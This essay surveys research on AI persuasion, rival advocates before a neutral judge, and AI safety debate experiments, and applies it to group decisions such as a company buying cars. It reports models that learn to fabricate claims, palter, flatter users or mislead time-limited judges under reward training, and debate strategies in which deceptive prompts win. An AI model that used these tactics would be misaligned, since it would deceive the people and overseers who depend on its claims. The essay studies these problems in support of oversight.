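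Persuasion seems to have come from the number of claims rather than their falsehood, and accuracy fell as the number grew. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The loss of accuracy is therefore a milder problem than it would be if listeners preferred falsehoods, because an advocate that dropped its false claims would lose only the persuasive effect of making more claims.

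These were private conversations about political opinions, in which nobody argued the opposing side and the participants had nothing to decide. The conversations are more like a group member talking alone with an agent before a meeting than like the meeting itself.

### More claims than a person can make

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the speakers were either language models or people with a strong incentive to persuade. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners, most of them about ten UK policy proposals. The human speakers included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

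The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still moved opinions 4.1 points less than it did. The gap to the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

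Across 13 groups of speakers, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Thirteen averages cannot prove that claims cause persuasion, but the listeners' ratings are consistent with that. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

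This affects neutrality when some members argue for themselves and others have an agent argue for them. Even after coaching, the debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, so if the AI replaced one of them, the group would hear more than 30 additional claims. A group decision support system could easily limit length and speed. That limit would remove most of this advantage, at least against skilled speakers, but it would not prevent false claims made within it.

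The effect extended to donations. When listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser from a fundraising firm. When the researchers contacted the policy participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human speakers' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

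The fading of the effect does little to help a group decision, because members usually choose soon after the discussion. The company would already have its 300 cars by the time the effect faded. A delay before the vote might help, but in the 2025 study more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and few groups can wait that long.

### Training on an audience's choices

The commercial models in these experiments were instructed to persuade at the time of the conversation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on what an audience liked. Each model wrote two pitches for the same product, two statements for the same election candidate or two posts about the same news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the majority's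 choice. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases for each task and used another language model to flag messages that departed from the source material. The table gives the results for the version that learned from comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

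| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In 925 comparisons between sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, human readers chose the trained model's pitch 56% of the time.

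But the headline numbers overstate the evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Its abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. For Llama in sales, the increase is about three flagged pitches in 1,024, which is smaller than the variation across the checker's three assessments of the untrained model. With a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

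An audience picking a winner by majority somewhat resembles a group taking a vote, but both messages always promoted the same product or candidate. The experiment therefore shows how competition changes the pitch, not whether buyers end up with a worse product. The simulated customers also read only the two pitches, and neither pitch's writer could point out that the other had invented the silicone. El and Zou accept that real people who know more about a product might punish such inventions.

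Fact-checking would not catch every misleading argument, either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. After this training, satisfaction rose in a simulated marketplace, but so did all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured. One was paltering, which means misleading somebody with true statements. An advocate for car D could palter by repeating that it is the cheapest of the four cars without mentioning that it runs on petrol.

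### Wrong answers that convince people

A well-known experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) seemed to show that ordinary training with human feedback could teach a model to defend wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks with correct answers, answering questions about a long story and solving programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

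People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and kept their arguments consistent. Their programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

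Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the training set-up was unusual. The program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

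Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups by giving both models the full story, using a newer Llama model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions had also lost text in about a third of cases. They report that the original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack full information too.

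Together, the two papers are the closest thing to evidence on how effort shifts between finding an answer and presenting it. When the model could not find the answer, training could improve only its presentation, but once it had the story, answering correctly was the easier way to earn the reward. Giving the relevant documents to both an agent and whoever judges its proposals may therefore protect a decision more than telling the agent to be honest. A committee member with three minutes to approve a recommendation based on a file she hasn't read is in much the same position as the faulty reward model.

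Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful. In a group, an agent like that would tell each member that their favourite car was an excellent choice, and the members would arrive at the meeting disagreeing more than they did at the start.

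### A prosecutor with no defence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing information by giving the speaker a fixed list of evidence. The researchers used records of 1,221 trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model, acting as prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Because the evidence was listed, the researchers could count every claim that had no basis in it.

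When a juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, a small Qwen model acting as prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. The number of claims it invented rose from about one per trial to more than six. It invented fewer when the juror started at 50% and was easier to convince. The tendency to invent claims also carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model had not trained on.

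In 8,800 further conversations, misrepresentation, fabrication, and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most closely associated with a larger shift. Logical argument was also associated with a larger shift. Training rewarded any tactic that worked, honest or not, and inventing evidence may have been easier to learn than arguing well. In the selection model, the advocate chooses from a fixed set of drafts, whereas training changes which drafts the advocate writes, so even its average draft can get worse.

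The result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 political conversations, in which made-up information did not increase persuasion. But the listeners in those conversations were people, while the juror was a language model. The political models also had plenty of real facts to use, whereas the prosecutor had only a short list. A group whose members rely on agents to read the arguments for them may be more like the trial than the conversations.

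Wei and colleagues could reduce the fabrications by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples to imitate and a penalty for misconduct. Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications did not reliably help on its own. The same model served as juror and auditor, and it found the fabrications as auditor because the researchers had asked it to look for them. During the trial, nobody asked it to look, and there was no defence counsel to point out which claims were not on the list of evidence.

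## When rival advocates inform a neutral judge

In many legal systems, each side argues its own case, and a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome decides. A group can do the same by having agents argue for different alternatives before a neutral judge, which could be a person, a committee or a program. Economists have worked out the conditions under which the judge learns the truth, and some of these conditions are hard to meet in a group decision.

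### Two advocates and three facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties can prove what they say and can withhold facts, but they can't invent them.

Suppose a company is choosing between cars B and C solely on cost over five years, and the cars differ in price, fuel and insurance costs. The price and fuel differences come from the board's car purchase, with diesel at €1.50 a litre, and the insurance difference is invented.

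| Fact | Favours | Worth per car |
|---|---|---|
| C costs less to buy | C | €1,907 |
| B uses less fuel | B | €2,700 |
| C costs less to insure | C | €500 |

B costs €293 less per car overall. A naive judge adds up only what it hears. If only C's advocate speaks, the judge hears about the price and the insurance and picks C, which costs the company €87,900 over 300 cars. If only B's advocate speaks, the judge picks B, but it would have done so even if C had been cheaper. When both speak, each discloses what the other leaves out, so the judge hears all three facts and picks B. If the insurance difference were €1,000, the same judge would correctly pick C.

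According to the biographical article *Paul Milgrom*, this result requires that both sides know the same facts and can prove them, and that one side wants the decision a naive judge would reach with full information. The last condition holds if there are only two options and each has an advocate.

A more sophisticated judge may need only one advocate. Suppose that only C has an advocate, and that the judge knows B uses zero, one or two litres less than C per 100 kilometres. The advocate can prove the true figure. If the difference were zero, the advocate would prove it, so silence means one or two. But if it were one, the advocate would prove that too, to stop the judge from suspecting two. Silence therefore means two, so the advocate can't hide the difference.

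This works only if the judge knows which facts exist and what the advocate wants. A judge who has never thought about insurance won't notice that nobody has mentioned it. An advocate can also admit something minor to look honest. *Strategic Argumentation* describes an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted the program cost more and handled errors worse than its competitors. A judge who doesn't know how many facts there are might conclude from this that the advocate is hiding nothing worse.

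Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between the parties is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed judge to make good decisions. Competition helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to serve the parties. A group decision can look like the second case, since the judge is supposed to serve the members whose agents are arguing. In other settings, good decisions require both competing parties and a sceptical judge.

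### Paying someone to look for evidence

The advocates in the car example already have their facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may do more to find facts than one neutral investigator. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the conditions for this: gathering information is costly, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, and the investigator's pay depends only on the decision.

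In a simplified example, the company will split its order between cars B and C unless the evidence favours one of them. Searching for evidence in favour of one car costs an agent €100 and succeeds 30% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the car it favours gets the whole order. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the company splits the order. The company can't usefully pay a bonus for a split, because an agent that did nothing would earn it.

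A neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever either car gets the whole order, and decides in advance how many searches to make. With one search, the chance of a bonus is 30%, and with two it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because its evidence sometimes cancels out the evidence from the first. Each search costs the investigator €100, so the bonus has to be at least €833 to make the second one worthwhile. At that bonus, the company pays €350 on average for €200 worth of work.

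Two advocates are cheaper than one neutral investigator. Each earns a bonus only if its own car gets the whole order, which happens 21% of the time if both search and never happens for an advocate that doesn't search. A bonus of €476 is enough to make both search, and the company pays €200 on average. If searches succeeded half the time, the advocates would still search, but no bonus could make the neutral investigator look at both sides, because a second search would not raise its chance of earning the bonus.

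Advocates lose this advantage if the company can pay for evidence directly. A bonus of €333 for each verified finding, whichever car it favours, would get a neutral investigator to make both searches, at an average total cost of €200. Paying this way is often possible with software agents, because the group can read their search logs and check what they found. The argument for advocates is stronger when the group can't tell a thorough search from a lazy one.

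### The burden of proof

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two ways of settling a dispute. In an adversarial procedure, the parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator, while in an inquisitorial one, the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin proves that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

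Suppose car B is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. B's advocate knows which it is 90% of the time, and C's advocate knows 30% of the time. Each proves what it knows if that helps its side, and otherwise says nothing. If neither offers proof, the judge should conclude that B is unreliable, because B's advocate would probably have proved it reliable if it were. The judge is then wrong only when B is reliable and its advocate doesn't know it, which happens 5% of the time. Now suppose an arbitrator knows the answer 60% of the time, the average of the two advocates, and otherwise guesses. The arbitrator is wrong 20% of the time.

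But the judge must know which advocate is better informed. If it put the burden on C's advocate by treating silence as a sign that B is reliable, it would be wrong 35% of the time. And if both advocates knew the answer 60% of the time, the judge would do no better than the arbitrator in this simplified version. In the 1996 working paper, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Here, raising how often C's advocate knows the answer from 30% to 40% doesn't change the error rate, while raising it from 90% to 100% for B's advocate removes every error. A group could use this by placing the burden of proof on the member whose agent has the best access to the facts.

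Other models give mixed results. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. They assume that each party presents only its most favourable evidence, so the court has to decide from two extremes, while a neutral inquisitor averages a sample. Similarly, the midpoint between the highest and lowest of ten measurements is more accurate than their average if the errors are spread evenly between fixed limits, but less accurate if the errors follow a bell curve, because a single extreme reading can shift the midpoint a long way.

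In experiments reported in *Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure*, Block, Parker and Dusek (1998) found that the inquisitorial procedure was better at uncovering a damaging fact that only one side knew, while the adversarial procedure was better when the opponent had some clue to it. This is probably because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask about, while one without a clue is no better placed than a neutral questioner and has less interest in being fair. Milgrom and Roberts's result assumes that both sides know the same facts, so it may not hold when only one side knows a damaging fact.

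### When more persuaders reveal more

Gentzkow and Kamenica study advocates who start out knowing no more than the judge and choose which tests to run. The tests are free, everyone sees the results, and the advocates choose at the same time. Competition can reduce what the judge learns even under these conditions.

In their example, two companies each make a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given consumer. Half the consumers buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better drug only if it is more than 50% likely to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its drug works for each consumer or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first.

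| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. So both reveal nothing and each sells to 25% of consumers, although each would sell to 34% if both revealed everything. Consumers would therefore learn more if the companies colluded.

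The problem is that each company can test only its own drug. If each could also test its competitor's, it would do so, and full disclosure would be a stable outcome. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this with a condition they call Blackwell-connected. It holds if each advocate, whatever the others do, can alone bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that competition can never leave the judge with less information than collusion, whatever the advocates want, if and only if this condition holds.

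The main step of the proof is by contradiction. If collusion revealed more than competition does, at least one advocate would have to prefer the more informative outcome, or the colluders would not have chosen it. That advocate can produce the extra information alone, so it would already have done so, and the competitive outcome would not have been stable.

If the condition holds and all the advocates can run the same tests, adding advocates can't reduce the information in the least informative stable outcome either. A group could move towards giving its agents the same tests by letting every agent investigate every alternative, instead of limiting each one to data on its own option.

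The theorem only compares competition with collusion. If all the advocates prefer silence, they would reveal nothing by colluding, so the theorem does not guarantee that competition would reveal anything. Competition may also reveal different information from collusion, and the judge might have found the colluders' information more useful.

Timing also matters, because advocates in most debates speak in turn, and one may hold back a helpful fact if it expects the reply to reveal something worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no advocate can drown out the others with useless messages. This assumption is less likely to hold for language models, which can make many more claims than a person can.

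### Claims that the judge cannot check

An advocate who offers no proof can claim anything. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of it in 1982. In a simple version, car B's fuel economy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The advocate knows the number and wants the judge to estimate it 0.1 too high.

If the judge believed exact numbers, the advocate would always add 0.1, so the judge can't trust them but can trust a vaguer message. Suppose the advocate says "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The judge then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At exactly 0.3, the advocate wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates. Below 0.3 it prefers "low" and above 0.3 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. With this much bias, the judge can't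 learn anything more precise. If the advocate wanted the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, the judge couldn't trust even "low" and "high".

That leaves only a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, because an advocate can't influence a judge who isn't listening and a judge can't learn from messages unrelated to the truth.

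A second advocate sometimes helps the judge. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999), a single biased expert withholds substantial information from the decision maker. Adding an expert with the opposite bias helps, but adding one with the same bias does not. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Battaglini, in which two advocates can reveal everything if the question has several dimensions, because the judge can rely on each advocate for the part of the question on which it has no reason to mislead. But if each advocate wants its own option to win whatever the facts are, each will say that its option is better, and the judge learns nothing from either.

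Many real claims fall between proof and cheap talk. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models two parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. In the model, the two parties never both testify, and either the adversarial or the inquisitorial procedure can be better.

The babbling equilibrium is harmless because the judge ignores the advocates and keeps its prior beliefs. But the political conversations and the Old Bailey trials suggest that real listeners may not ignore empty claims. An opponent who can show that a claim is false would restore some of the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts require, and experiments on debate between language models test whether judges benefit from such an opponent.

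### Unequal advocates and many-sided debates

Milgrom and Roberts's result also fails if one advocate is less able than the other. If B's advocate never finds the fuel figures, the naive judge hears only the facts that favour C and picks it. The judge has no way of knowing that one advocate did a poor job, because every statement was true and each car had an advocate.

Group debates can also have many sides. In *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022) simulated debates in which seven agents each try to move a shared verdict towards their own view. Each agent starts out knowing a random selection of the debate's 20 possible arguments. An argument's strength is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the strengths of its attackers. An unattacked proposal has a strength of 1. One attack lowers it to 0.5, and an attack on that attacker raises it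 to 0.67.

Each agent forms its own view by applying this formula to the arguments it knows, while the public verdict counts only the arguments that agents have played. In every round, an agent can add an argument that brings the verdict closer to its view. If the verdict is already close enough, the agent can add only an argument that keeps it close enough. Agents can also learn arguments from each other, but they are more likely to learn those that favour their own view. The debate ends when no agent adds another argument.

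Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues ran 1,000 debates for each of their hypotheses. Agents that knew more arguments at the start tended to end up closer to the verdict (the correlation with final distance was −0.41). Having allies with identical arguments helped less (−0.29), because repeating an argument doesn't make it count twice. A group of ignorant agents with the same arguments couldn't stop one knowledgeable opponent from swaying the debate.

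The better-equipped agent gets more of what it wants, but this may not be entirely a failure of neutrality. Some of the correlation may reflect better information instead of more influence, because no agent in the simulation can lie, and an agent that knows nearly all the arguments already has nearly the view that a complete debate would produce.

When the agents were more willing to learn, the verdict was closer to a benchmark that pools everyone's arguments and weights each by how many agents hold it (a correlation of −0.55 between willingness to learn and the gap). The correlation was only −0.06 when the agents could vote on arguments, so voting, a common feature of debate websites, nearly eliminated one of the procedure's best properties. The tests did not measure how close the verdict came to the value based on all 20 arguments, which is the closest the simulation has to a correct answer.

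### Facts and alternatives without an advocate

Rivals have no reason to reveal a fact that hurts them both. B and C are diesel cars. If the city plans to ban diesels from its centre, neither car's advocate gains by mentioning the plan, because it doesn't help either car beat the other and might lead the company to reject both. The ban would be a reason to choose D, the only petrol car, but D has no advocate to mention it.

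Advocates may also stay silent about facts that they would all like the judge to know. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, every advocate would most like the judge to know two facts, but would rather the judge knew neither than only one. Suppose B and C share an engine that the manufacturer recalled and then repaired successfully. One advocate can prove the recall and the other can prove the repair. Either fact alone would worry the judge, so each advocate waits for the other to speak and the judge hears nothing. If either advocate could prove both facts, it would present them both.

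Missing alternatives are a bigger problem for groups. Suppose three members each rate their own favourite car 1.0 and the other members' favourites 0.2, and all three rate a fourth car 0.8. Each member has an agent that earns a reward only if that member's favourite wins. The agents will reveal every flaw in their rivals' cars, so the judge will learn a great deal about three cars that would each give the group a total satisfaction of 1.4, but no agent will mention the fourth car, which would give the group 2.4.

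Better evidence about the three favourites can't fix this, and neither can more honesty, since none of the agents has said anything false. Milgrom and Roberts's result doesn't apply, because no advocate wants the decision that the judge would reach with full information. Even a sceptical judge can't infer anything from the advocates' silence about the fourth car unless it knows that the car exists. This situation is not unusual, because a debate in which every agent argues for its member's first choice leaves out any option that is everyone's second choice, and such an option is often the best compromise.

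The group could appoint an advocate for every car on its list, but the judge would have more to read, and an unlisted car would still have no advocate. The group could also reward each agent for its member's satisfaction. An agent would then get 0.8 by proposing the fourth car, 1.0 if its member's favourite won, and 0.2 if another member's favourite won. It would gain by not mentioning the fourth car only if its member's favourite had more than a 75% chance of winning, and that can be true for at most one of the three agents.

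## Experiments with debate before a judge

The prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment could invent evidence because nobody in the courtroom had a reason to object. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to challenge false claims. AI safety researchers have studied debate since 2018, mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Their experiments measure how often a judge reaches the right answer after reading the arguments of two competing language models.

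### How a debate works

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. The experimenter chooses a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and assigns one answer to each debater. The debaters are often two copies of the same language model.
2. The debaters exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, either in turn or at the same time.
3. A judge, who is a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer. The judge may be unable to see a text that the debaters have read, or may simply be less capable than they are.
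4. The experimenter repeats the debate with the sides or the speaking order swapped, so that neither debater benefits from having the easier answer or the better position.

If the experimenter also trains the debaters, each one gets a reward when the judge picks its answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In most versions, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

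Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) restate its central idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* as the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose car B's advocate falsely claims that B uses less fuel than C in town. The advocate must then keep everything it says consistent with that claim, while its opponent can contradict it with one line from the specifications. The judge can check that line without knowing anything about diesel engines. Irving and colleagues left open whether people would be good enough judges for this to work.

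### Debates about a hidden text

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that the debaters read and the judge did not. According to a summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates failed to make judges more accurate in 2022, but debate did better than consultancy in a 2023 study.

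In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. In the political conversations described earlier, the same kind of selection made the speaker's claims less accurate. But that speaker had no opponent, whereas Khan's debaters faced one who had read the same text.

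In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model to win debates. In a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers reports that debate was the only procedure they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became stronger.

These results depended on the debaters seeing text that was hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and there it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it check an argument.

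That fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory, in which competition works because the parties can prove what they say. The judge in Arnesen's experiment saw the text only through quotations the debaters chose to reveal, which served as a kind of proof. An agent that has read 300 pages of tender documents for a busy committee is in a similar position to those debaters. If every member already has the same short table of prices and fuel figures, a debate can reveal less.

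### Selecting debaters for winning or for truth

Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because a debate also gives the judge a second source of information. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) kept the debates and changed what the debaters were selected for. Its program, DebateQD, improves the written instructions, or prompts, that tell each debater how to argue, without retraining the language model.

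The program starts with 35 prompts for debaters, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Examples include an instruction to use statistics (rationality), a statement that the debater is God (authority) and an instruction to invent data (deception). The debaters then argue about QuALITY questions before a judge that hasn't seen the text. After each generation, the program drops the lower-rated half of each family and has a language model write new variants of the rest. In the inept family, it keeps the worst prompts instead, to check that selection is working. A run lasts 20 generations.

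The ratings are Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. In the condition that rewards winning, the expected chance that strategy i beats strategy j depends on the difference between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

A strategy rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. The program chooses the ratings whose predicted win rates best match the observed results, without using the correct answers.

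In the condition that rewards truth, two strategies form a team and the question takes the place of the opponent. The expected chance that team T leads the judge to the correct answer on question q is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rq − RT) / 400))

Here Rq is the difficulty of the question. A team rated 200 points above that difficulty should succeed 76% of the time.

Although the teammates share an aim, they aren't deliberating cooperatively, because they have to defend opposite answers and can't change their minds. The one with the wrong answer therefore helps the team most by losing. The conditions differ mainly in the reward, but the model that writes new prompts also has instructions to make them persuasive in one condition and truth-seeking in the other.

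Reedi and colleagues mainly report the train-test gap, the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection minus its accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap suggests that the strategies fit the training questions too closely. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over the 15 highest-rated entries in each condition, for Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

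| Questions in each set | 7B, winning | 7B, truth | 32B, winning | 32B, truth | 72B, winning | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

According to the paper's abstract, rewarding winning made the gap up to 13.94% smaller. That figure is the difference between −2.27 and 11.67, from the smallest model with three training questions and three test questions, where each test question accounts for 33 percentage points. With 100 questions, rewarding winning gave a smaller gap than rewarding truth for the smallest model (by 0.6 points) and the largest (by 3.2), but a larger gap for the middle one (by 1.6).

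Rewarding winning gave the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In six of those ten, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stronger evidence than the count of 10 in 12. But the intervals appear to come from resampling the top-rated entries, not the questions, so they don't measure how much the gap would change with three other texts.

A smaller gap also doesn't mean higher accuracy. Strategies that score 90% in training and 80% on new questions have a gap of 10 points, and strategies that score 70% on both have no gap, but the first are more accurate on new questions. Some of the difference in gaps was to be expected, because selection for winning never uses the correct answers and so has less opportunity to fit them too closely.

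Reedi and colleagues report that, on new questions, strategies selected for winning often matched or exceeded the accuracy of those selected for truth. They plot these accuracies but give no table of values or intervals, so a cautious reading is that rewarding winning did about as well as rewarding truth. That would still be useful, because rewarding winning doesn't require an answer key, which a group that needs a debate won't have.

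However, the winning strategies were not always honest. In the run with the smallest model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The run ended there, so it's unclear whether the deceptive strategies would have stayed ahead. In one example of how deceptive prompts evolved, the later prompts instruct the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic and to stress the overwhelming consensus among experts, although the questions were about reading passages, which rarely have leading authorities.

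The judge received only the question, the two answers and the debate, so it couldn't check a quotation or a claim of expertise against the text. Reedi and colleagues still found a strong correlation (0.89) between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy in a run with 10 questions. But they included the deliberately inept strategies in the calculation, which probably made the correlation stronger than it would be among competent strategies alone. Reedi and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't select for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

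### Stronger debaters in 2026

If debate becomes more useful as debaters improve, recent models should do better than the ones in these experiments. The results from 2026 are mixed.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They chose human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate. Among those who read a single consultant's case, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate judges also had more room to improve because they started about 10 points lower than the consultant group.

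Combining several judges helped more. When the researchers grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate test, letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A group that acts as its own judge might therefore do better to vote right after a debate than to discuss it further.

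When the judges were language models, the effect of debate depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, one copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another copy criticised it, and the weaker model judged. Debate helped the judge more than consultancy did in three of the five pairs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge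 at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions that it would otherwise have accepted. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment is better evidence for having an independent critic than for assigning someone to disagree.

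Skilled arguing can still mislead the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tricks such as jargon and padding moved human verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. However, the researchers had kept only debates in which a trick swayed at least one model judge.

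### Letting the debaters change their minds

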